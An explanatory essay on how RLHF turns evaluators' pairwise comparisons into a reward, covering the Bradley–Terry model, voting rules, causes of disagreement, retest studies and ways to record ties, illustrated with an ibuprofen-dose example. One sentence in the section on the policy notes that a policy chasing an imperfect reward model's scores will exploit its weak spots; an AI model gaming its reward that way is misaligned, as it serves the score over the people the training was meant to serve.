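# Representing disagreement among evaluators when training AI systems on preferences

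## How comparisons become a reward, and three ways to represent disagreement

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, partly on comparisons, in which an evaluator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evaluator is normally a person, though developers also use models.

Evaluators often disagree. Two careful people can read the same pair of responses and prefer different ones, and a third may call them equal or decline to choose. Training needs something to maximise, which in the standard method is one number per response. Turning the evaluators' judgments into that number settles their disagreement in some way, even if nobody deliberately chose how.

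### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

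Comparisons are only one source of training signal today. Lambert also lists worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparisons are used mainly where no such check exists, on matters like tone, safety or helpfulness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

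A comparison contains no score, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. Almost everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every response a positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide through, and the Bradley–Terry model takes its usual form:

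P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

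Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. For each comparison the reward model pays a penalty, the loss:

Loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

If the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred response two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

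Suppose evaluators split 60 to 40 on one pair and no other data bear on it. The loss is then lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if all the evaluators shared one mild preference and each chose against it 40 per cent of the time. The formula does not distinguish between these two situations. It assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that all evaluators have the same underlying preferences and that their choices differ only by chance.

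In practice, many things affect a judgement without reaching the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The evaluator's identity is the clearest example, because developers usually pool comparisons without identifying who made them.

### From the reward to the policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest average score. Liu and colleagues explain why developers hold back from that: the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint will find its weak spots. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

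average reward − τ × (distance of the policy from the reference model)

The reference model is typically the language model after the first step. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer sets τ, the weight of the penalty. Under the best possible policy for this objective, the probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

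Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, and the 60–40 split between them gives a reward gap of 0.41. The best policy then gives the majority's response 60 per cent of the time when τ is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1. A narrow majority among evaluators can thus become near certainty in the output, through a setting that no evaluator saw. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the exact figures will differ, but a lower τ still favours the majority's response more.

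Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization, replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's, so it still assumes a single score per response.

### Five evaluators and a headache

A small example makes the choices easier to follow. A user writes that they have had a headache since the morning and asks how much ibuprofen they can take. The policy offers three responses:

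- X gives the usual adult dose in two sentences and adds who should not take the drug.
- Y gives no dose. It asks about other medicines and sends the user to a pharmacist.
- Z gives the same dose and the same warning as X, but buries them in four paragraphs about headaches in general.

Evaluators 1 and 2 rank the responses X, Z, Y, from best to worst. Evaluators 3, 4 and 5 rank them Y, X, Z. The rankings come from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, where five people rank the colours red, blue and green; the headache is an invented dressing for them. Counting the evaluators pair by pair gives this:

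| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 5 | 0 |
| Y against X | 3 | 2 |
| Y against Z | 3 | 2 |

All five evaluators prefer X to Z, as expected, because Z is X with padding. They disagree about Y, but the rankings alone don't establish why. Evaluators 1 and 2 may want the question answered, while the other three may think it careless to name a dose to a stranger. The rankings would also look the same if evaluators 3 to 5 had followed an instruction sheet that forbade medical doses.

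Every evaluator in the example has judged every pair, which is not true of real data. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe how preference training differs from an election. Voters in an election face a short, fixed list of candidates, and theory often assumes that each voter ranks them all. In preference training, the supply of possible responses is endless, each evaluator sees only a small part of it, and few evaluators see any given response. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. A real dataset might contain one judgement from evaluator 4 on Y and X, and no other judgement of either response.

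Pooling the judgements also loses the record of who made which comparison. In this example, a reader could still work out the five rankings from the counts, given that each evaluator ranked all three responses, because everyone agrees on the order of X and Z. This isn't always possible. If one evaluator ranks the responses X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, every pair is tied at one vote each. Two evaluators who rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y produce the same three ties, so the pooled counts can't distinguish the two groups.

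### Ties, incomparable responses and not knowing

Each of the five evaluators had a definite view of every pair, but people do not always have one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers to a comparison: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Most preference data for language models do not allow the last answer. In the usual arrangement, described in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the evaluator has to pick one of the responses even if she finds them incomparable.

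That arrangement relies on an axiom called completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formally defines it as the condition that, for any two options, a person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. Much of economics takes this for granted, but it may not hold for a given evaluator. A sixth person, looking at X and Y for the first time, shows how it can fail.

She may find the two equally good. A tie is a definite judgement about their value. If X then improved slightly, say by losing a clumsy phrase, she would prefer X.

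Or she may see that X is more useful to someone in pain and that Y is safer, but have no rate at which to trade usefulness against safety. The responses are then incomparable for her, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Removing a clumsy phrase from X would probably not make her prefer it. Drago and colleagues model such a person with a separate score for each objective. One response is clearly preferred when it scores higher on every objective, and the two are incomparable when the objectives favor different responses. Their example is a self-driving car that can go faster by being less safe.

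Or she may not know whether the dose in X is right. One of the two responses may well be better by her own standards, and she could find out which by reading the leaflet in the packet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as incompleteness that can be resolved in exactly one way, and gives lack of knowledge as its most natural cause. More information about ibuprofen would resolve it, but would not help someone torn between usefulness and caution.

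These cases can look alike in a dataset. A silent comparison is a pair on which an evaluator states no preference for any reason, including reasons unrelated to value. She may have run out of time, never seen the pair, or had no need to decide, since someone who knows which of five things she wants does not have to rank the other four. Drago and colleagues distinguish incomparability caused by a real conflict between objectives from incomparability caused by incomplete data, an ambiguous request or an irrational evaluator, and they note that practical methods discard both kinds of sample.

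### What each representation keeps

The same ideas apply to a group. A complete ranking orders every pair of options or marks them as exactly tied. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked but is consistent, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A set of rankings contains several complete rankings without merging them.

Suppose the designer wants one complete ranking of the headache responses. X goes above Z, since everyone agrees on that. Wherever Y goes, the ranking contradicts some of the evaluators. Evaluators 1 and 2 disagree if Y is above Z, and the other three disagree if Y is anywhere but the top. A tie between X and Y contradicts all five, because each of them thinks one of the two is better. A single reward has the same problem, because any two scores are either equal or different, so scoring the responses ranks them completely and also sets distances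 between them.

The set of rankings keeps every evaluator's view in two entries: X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z. The designer can also store the shares, 40 per cent for the first order and 60 per cent for the second. If the designer omits them, a lone dissenter among a hundred evaluators counts for as much as two among five. But storing the shares makes the record depend on who did the judging, and Dai and Fleisig warn that evaluators may not represent the wider population, so the shares are only about as trustworthy as the way the evaluators were recruited.

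The unanimous partial order keeps only the comparisons that every evaluator accepts. Here, the only one is that X is better than Z, so Y is unranked against both. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews this construction in research on decisions with several criteria. The construction takes two rankings, keeps the judgements they share, and treats pairs on which they disagree as incomparable. The paper also describes methods that start from a class of candidate rankings and count one option as "necessarily preferred" to another when it ranks higher in every candidate ranking that fits the evidence.

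So a set of rankings always yields a partial order, but the rankings can't be recovered from it. The strict rankings Y > X > Z, X > Z > Y and X > Y > Z all place X above Z. Nobody in the example holds the last one, but the partial order can't exclude it. The partial order also doesn't record how many evaluators hold each ranking, so it would be the same if 99 out of 100 put Y on top.

This partial order also leaves X and Y unranked for a different reason than the sixth evaluator did. She could not rank them. Evaluators 1 to 5 each did, and the pair is unranked only because their answers conflict, so a designer would be wrong to read the gap as hesitation by any of them.

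### Borda, Condorcet and Pareto on the same counts

If the designer wants one ranking, some rule has to produce it. Social choice theory studies such rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. They disagreed about who should win an election, and the headache example is the kind of case in which their methods pick different winners.

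The Borda count scores an option by how often evaluators prefer it to the other options. X wins five comparisons against Z and two against Y, which makes 7. Y wins three against each rival, which makes 6. Z has only its two wins over Y. Points for position lead to the same totals: two for a first place, one for a second, none for a third. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the count as an average chance of being preferred, and over the other two responses that comes to 70 per cent for X, 60 for Y and 20 for Z. The resulting order is X, Y, Z, the one ranking that fits the unanimous judgement and that no evaluator holds. (Under certain conditions Bradley–Terry training orders responses by this count, as the same authors prove.)

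A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Y beats both X and Z by 3 to 2, so Y is the Condorcet winner, and the full majority order is Y, X, Z.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose one evaluator ranks X > Y > Z, another ranks Z > X > Y, and a third ranks Y > Z > X. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each evaluator's ranking is consistent.

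Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. If everyone prefers one option to another, the result must rank it higher. For these five evaluators, that means X must rank above Z, which is exactly what the unanimous partial order says. The Borda order, the majority order and evaluator 1's ranking (X, Z, Y) all satisfy this. The requirement therefore rules out bad results without determining whether X or Y should rank higher.

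### The order of decisions

A designer makes these choices in order, because each one limits the later ones. The first step is to find the cause of the disagreement. If evaluators 3 to 5 did work from a different instruction sheet, correcting the sheet and collecting the comparisons again will work better than any representation of the conflict.

Next, the form that evaluators fill in determines whether they can record a tie, an incomparable pair or a "don't know", and whether the record identifies them. Nobody can recover this information later from a file that lists only winners and losers.

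The choice of how to represent disagreement arises only after this step. Liu and colleagues ask whether the estimate should target an average over everyone, a separate answer for each subgroup or person, or some robust aggregate. Producing one complete ranking requires a voting rule, which is either chosen explicitly or implied by the loss function. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A set of rankings, or the partial order derived from it, leaves the disagreement unresolved.

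A partial order can leave the disagreement unresolved, but the policy still has to respond to the user with a headache. The order rules out Z but does not choose between X and Y, so the designer has to decide whether the policy picks at random, asks a question, follows the majority, or hands the matter to a person. The designer then tests the finished system on evaluators and responses not used in training, to see whether it still reflects a three-to-two split.

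## Finding out why evaluators disagree

Evaluators 3, 4 and 5 prefer Y, which gives no dose of ibuprofen, to X, which gives one. They may have misread the dose in X as ten times too high, in which case their judgements are mistakes that the designer should correct. Or they may have pictured a child with the headache while evaluators 1 and 2 pictured an adult. The prompt was then ambiguous, and the designer can state the user's age or train the policy to ask for it. Or all five may have read the same words, pictured the same user and still disagreed about whether a chatbot should name a dose to a stranger. Only this last case is a difference of values for a reward or a ranking to represent.

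The evaluators split three to two in each case, so a designer can't tell from the count whether the minority made a mistake or holds different values. A designer who picks a representation before looking for the cause may preserve a mistake or let the majority override a minority's values.

### What people disagreed about in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two existing datasets whose earlier releases had given only one merged judgement per pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four evaluators compared each pair, picked the better response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five evaluators each, who scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference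 and a larger one as significant.

A pair of responses counted as diverging if its evaluators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Requiring significant preferences in both directions lowers these figures to 11 and 15 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

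| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
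| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets. The frequencies depend heavily on the prompts. For example, MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, while two of the causes connected with safety and refusal never appear in the HelpSteer2 column.

Errors contribute to only 14 and 24 per cent of the diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes, although dissent is usually treated as noise.

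The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Three authors checked the list by separately assigning causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.68 and 0.62 on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers. Even careful readers with a shared list therefore often differ about why other people disagreed, and a gap of a few points between two rows of the table means little.

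The other weakness, which matters more here, is that different people judged each pair and the analysis includes no repeat judgements by the same person. Someone who prefers the longer response today might prefer the shorter one another day, and anyone reading the two responses would attribute both choices to taste in length.

### What an agreement statistic measures

The scale on which 0 stands for chance belongs to a family of statistics called kappa:

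kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the latter in a version that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement is similar in newer data from specialists. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. If both answers are equally common, two experts would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.214 divided by 0.5, or 0.428, which matches the figure in the paper. Agreement was higher on law (0.503) and science (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

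That pattern fits the idea that people disagree more on questions that facts do less to settle. Kappa isn't enough to confirm this, because misreadings, vague prompts, wavering evaluators and opposed values all lower it in the same way.

A model can match people's judgements more often than people match each other's, so designers also misuse agreement when they treat it as a limit on accuracy. The paper does this when it takes 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these judgements. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one response in a pair. Two people drawn at random agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random person 60 per cent of the time. The best possible accuracy is never below the rate at which two people agree, and on contested pairs it is higher.

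Evaluators may also disagree because some lack expertise. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that ordinary evaluators agreed with domain experts about 70 per cent of the time, and AI evaluators about 64 per cent. Some of the ordinary evaluators' disagreement with experts may not be error, since the experts who judged research reports agreed with each other hardly more than 70 per cent of the time, though on a different task.

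### The same person, asked again

The most direct way to test a preference is to ask the same person for it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer used personal information about them and the other did not, so they were as well placed as anyone to judge. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had originally rated the response "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had rated it "slightly better".

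The sample is small, so the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The form also allowed "about the same", so some of the changed answers may be switches to a tie rather than reversals. Even so, an evaluator who gives the same answer only two times in three probably isn't reporting a settled preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that the whole field has skipped this question. Their argument draws on sixty years of survey research, in which people regularly answer questions on which they hold no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They sort responses into four kinds, each with its own treatment:

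- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. The designer should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the evaluator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but may not hold in another context.
- A measurement artifact comes from the form or the instructions, which need fixing.
- A genuine preference stays much the same across time and wording. Only here do methods for representing diverse values apply in full.

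Their evidence comes from two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which an evaluator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One evaluator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all judgements.

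PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, allows a better estimate of how consistently each person rates. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts.

A score from 0 to 100 is easier to shift than a choice between two texts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparison is sometimes the more direct task, and that many judgements about clear differences in quality are probably stable. They also discuss the objection that a better noise model could account for the inconsistency. On this view, someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which can be reasonable to train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences,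 but not where no preference exists or where the answer follows surface features such as wording or order, which the reward model should not learn.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) casts further doubt on the reasons evaluators give. It tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Fifty participants chose between two AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers then swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Participants noticed 9 per cent of the swaps. Some then justified the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. The result shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of a firm preference, but it does not show that the choices were random, because people can miss a swap and still have had good grounds for choosing.

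### An even split with nothing even about it

If evaluators waver, the natural reading is that the two responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows why that can be wrong. In this model the evaluator has limited attention, and the log-odds of a choice (the quantity that the Bradley–Terry model equates with the reward difference) have two parts:

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

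The default covers habits such as favouring the first response or the more familiar format. The true difference is the one the evaluator would see after careful thought. If the default is zero, a true difference of 0.4 with full attention (1) gives log-odds of 0.4, and so does a true difference of 4 with attention of 0.1. Either way, evaluators choose the better response about 60 per cent of the time. In Xing's terms, the first comparison is hard because it is close, and the second because the difference is hidden.

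For example, if X contained a dangerous dosing error that most readers overlook, the split might look like a mild difference of taste. More comparisons would not reveal the error, since they only measure the product of attention and difference more exactly. Even learning which response is better would take many comparisons. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of that product, so a tenth of the attention with the same difference requires about a hundred times as many.

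Xing proposes recording how long evaluators take to choose. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar was closer but carried only 0.0001 bits of information about how much closer it was, while their response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, everything relevant was visible on the screen, and no one has yet tested whether response times can expose an overlooked error in a long text.

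An evaluator may also find both responses acceptable and pick one only because the form requires a choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) accounts for this with a statistical model that separates the answers a person would consistently accept, the errors she makes, and the effect of forcing her to choose one answer.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice by asking 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with a short written reason. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. In 70 per cent of the 321 sets of judgements, the participant accepted more than one response. On 79 per cent of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two participants. A method that keeps a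 single winner would discard all but one of these responses.

The 79 per cent figure is not by itself evidence of hidden agreement about particular responses, because the overall acceptance rate is enough to explain it. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65 per cent. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support.

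The written reasons are better evidence. One participant group approved two answers about solidarity with Gaza at work, one practical and one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which can correctly be read as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A sample of 20 can't show how common such cases are, as they acknowledge, but it does show a kind of disagreement that a forced choice would create.

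### Two pairs that both split 60 to 40

The table gives hypothetical results for two pairs of responses. The first pair is Y against X from the headache example, and the second is X against W, a version of X that puts the warning before the dose. The five evaluators each judge both pairs ten times, on different days, without remembering their earlier answers. Each number is how many times an evaluator chose the first response in the pair.

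| Pair | Ev. 1 | Ev. 2 | Ev. 3 | Ev. 4 | Ev. 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y against X | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 50 |
| W against X | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 30 of 50 |

Evaluators split into two firm camps on the first pair, while on the second they all have the same mild preference and waver in their choices. Pooling their judgements gives both pairs the same count, and therefore the same Bradley–Terry gap, however many judgements the designer collects.

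People asked the same question ten times would remember their answers, but asking twice already gives some evidence. On the first pair, all five evaluators repeat their answer. On the second, an evaluator who chooses W with a 60 per cent chance each time repeats her answer 52 per cent of the time, and the chance that all five do so is about 4 per cent. One evaluator repeating her answer is almost no evidence that her preference is stable, because an evaluator who wavers does so about half the time.

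A simple ratio extends this to real data, where most pairs lie somewhere between the two extremes:

share due to wavering = how often one person changes her answer / how often two different people disagree

When a large pool of evaluators splits 60 to 40, two of them picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time. If individuals also change their answers 48 per cent of the time when asked again, this inconsistency explains all of the disagreement. If they change 16 per cent of the time, it explains a third, and if they never change, it explains none. Ghafouri and colleagues propose dividing the variation similarly, with one part estimated from inconsistent answers and the other from answers that are consistent but opposed.

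The ratio separates wavering from firm division but does not explain either. Evaluators whose instruction sheet forbade medical doses would choose Y every time. So would an evaluator who takes "helpful" to mean "cautious" when her colleagues take it to mean "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues say no consistency check can detect this second problem, so the designer has to ask people how they understood the question. To investigate wavering, the designer can give the evaluators the ibuprofen leaflet and more time. If their answers then settle, the difference between the responses was hidden. If they keep wavering, the difference is probably small.

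### What filtering removes

Many teams delete contested examples without finding out why evaluators disagreed. The first public release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 pairs because it left out those with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues later restored. Such filtering removes some mistakes, but 76 per cent of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues sampled had no error among their causes. If the deleted pairs were similar, most of them reflected disagreement about length, format, taste or the meaning of the prompt. Filtering also raises agreement statistics without making people agree more. Users will still send the kinds of prompts that produced the deleted pairs, and the reward model will have to score responses to them.

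A milder version is to drop weak preferences. After the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements, 291 of 821, for its rubric learning and tests. This gives a cleaner signal, but the model's accuracy of 72.8 per cent therefore applies to the easier comparisons.

Some teams instead filter out evaluators who seem unreliable. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency makes judgements more lenient. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the filter changes whose standard of harm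 prevails. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces a better reward model.

A safer practice is to keep every judgement, mark the doubtful ones, and train with and without them. The designer can then see how removing them changes the result.

### Collecting comparisons so that the cause can be found

Four additions to ordinary data collection make most of these distinctions possible. Not every pair needs them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small repeated subset would be informative, though how small it can be is an open question.

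1. **Several evaluators per pair.** With three evaluators, a pair on which the population splits 60 to 40 comes out unanimous 28 per cent of the time. With five, that falls to 9 per cent.
2. **A code for each evaluator**, stored with every judgement, along with the version of the instructions and any group membership that matters and that the person has agreed to share. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated emotional scenarios, and the researchers compared each person's departures from the consensus across two random halves of her ratings. The halves correlated at 0.66, against roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the identities. Emotion ratings are not preferences, but the same check works on comparisons and costs nothing once the codes exist.
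3. **Repeated pairs**, some days later, with earlier answers out of sight. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar people find AI responses, reversed the order of the two responses on the repeat and mixed in pairs of identical responses. Reversal exposes a habit of choosing the first response, and identical pairs expose people who aren't reading.
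4. **A short reason**, in a sentence or two. Choice blindness is a warning against taking it as proof, but a reason such as "the dose is wrong" or "I assumed this was a child" gives the designer something to check.

The results then point to a next step:

| What the designer sees | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A reason that a check shows to be false | Error | Correct the judgement |
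| Reasons that assume different users or tasks | Ambiguous prompt | Add the missing detail, or train the policy to ask |
| Firm camps that match instruction versions or readings of a word | Faulty instructions | Rewrite them and collect again |
| Answers that change, then settle with more time or information | Hidden difference | Use the informed judgements |
| Answers that keep changing | Small difference or no preference | Give the pair less weight, or offer a tie |
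| Firm camps that share the facts and the reading | Taste or values | Represent the disagreement |

The checks at the top of the table come first because they take little effort and because an error or an ambiguous prompt can produce any of the patterns below them. A pair can also fall into several rows at once. In the headache example, evaluator 3 might have misread the dose while evaluators 4 and 5 object to naming one at all. Correcting evaluator 3's judgement could turn a 3–2 majority for Y into a 3–2 majority for X, but evaluators 4 and 5 would still firmly object.

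## Recording ties and silence, and training on them

Even after the designer has corrected misreadings and clarified vague prompts, some evaluators will compare two responses and not judge either one better. Most forms still require them to pick one. Allowing other answers preserves more information, but the designer then has to decide what each answer means and what the reward model should learn from it.

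### What a silent comparison can mean

The sixth evaluator in the headache example states no preference between X, which gives the dose of ibuprofen, and Y, which sends the user to a pharmacist. She could be silent for at least five different reasons, and each needs its own answer option.

| What she thinks | What the designer learns | Answer option |
|---|---|---|
| They are worth the same | The difference is zero | "Equally good" or "equally bad" |
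| I can't see which is better | Any difference is too small for her to notice | "Too close to tell" |
| I don't know enough about ibuprofen | Someone else should judge this pair | "I can't judge this" |
| X is more useful, Y is safer, and I can't weigh one against the other | Each response is better in some respect | "Each is better in a different way" |
| I'd rather move on | Nothing, unless people skip some pairs more than others | "Skip", with a log of pairs she never saw |

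Offering every option on every pair would slow evaluators down. A shorter form could offer "first", "second" and "no preference", and ask for a reason only when an evaluator chooses "no preference".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early and influential experiment in which people compared two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. A preference became a label that put all the probability on the chosen clip, and "equally good" became a label that split it evenly. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the database, so the reward model learned from ties but not from those pairs.

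Without any such option, much of the information cannot be recovered. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall lean towards one response but not how many people had a preference at all. For example, 100 evaluators with firm views might split 60 to 40, but 20 who prefer the first response and 80 who choose at random would produce the same split on average. Asking the same people again reveals how much of the disagreement lasts, and an option to abstain reveals how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues checked this only on synthetic data built to match the theory. Their measure also combines ties, refusals and incomparable pairs, so a single "abstain" button would still not distinguish between the rows of the table.

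### The small-improvement test

Evaluators may not use the options as the designer intended, and someone who is torn may well click "equally good". Philosophers have a test for distinguishing being torn from judging two options equally good, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to AI systems. Suppose an evaluator prefers neither X nor Y. The designer then makes a slightly better version of X, called X+, which the evaluator prefers to X. If X and Y are equally good, she must also prefer X+ to Y, because X+ is better than something exactly as good as Y. If she still has no preference between X+ and Y, then X and Y were not equally good.

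Wang's main example is a student of Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled the choice for him, as it would have if the two options had been exactly tied.

A designer can run the test by taking pairs that evaluators called ties, fixing one small fault in one of the responses, and asking them to compare the pair again. The result can mislead, because evaluators who can't see small differences may look torn. Suppose an evaluator notices only differences of more than one point, and that X, Y and X+ (the improved X) are worth 0, 0.5 and 1.2 points to her. She notices that X+ is better than X, but she calls Y a tie with both, even though she isn't torn.

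A larger improvement solves this. If she can't tell X from Y, then Y is at most one point better than X, so improving X by more than two points must make it noticeably better than Y. But the improvement must not be so large that it outweighs a real conflict between usefulness and safety. The designer doesn't know either limit in advance and should try improvements of several sizes. If an evaluator remains undecided through several noticeable improvements, the options are probably not nearly tied.

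She may still be silent because she lacks information, which showing her the ibuprofen leaflet would reveal. Wang mentions that a minority of philosophers think every hard choice is hard for this reason, but a designer can try the leaflet without settling that dispute.

### What a forced choice does to a torn evaluator

Benavoli and colleagues model what happens when the form makes her choose anyway. She has two utilities, which in this example are usefulness and safety. To answer, she combines them with a weight w on usefulness and 1 − w on safety. She has no settled weight, so w comes out a little differently each time. If it varies around its average with a small spread (its standard deviation), then approximately:

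P(first preferred) = Φ( average difference / (spread × |difference in usefulness − difference in safety|) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The average difference is the difference she would see if w took its average value.

Suppose X is 1 point more useful than Y and 0.8 points less safe, and the evaluator's weight on usefulness, w, has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average difference in her scores is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, and its standard deviation is 0.1 × (1 − (−0.8)) = 0.18. The formula therefore gives Φ(0.1/0.18), or about 71 per cent. The weights give the same figure directly, because she chooses X whenever w is above 0.444, which is 0.56 standard deviations below its average.

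Now suppose X is better than Y by 0.1 on both usefulness and safety. The average difference is again 0.1, but the utilities no longer conflict, so X scores higher under every possible weight and she always chooses it. Real evaluators would sometimes miss such a small difference, which this formula doesn't account for.

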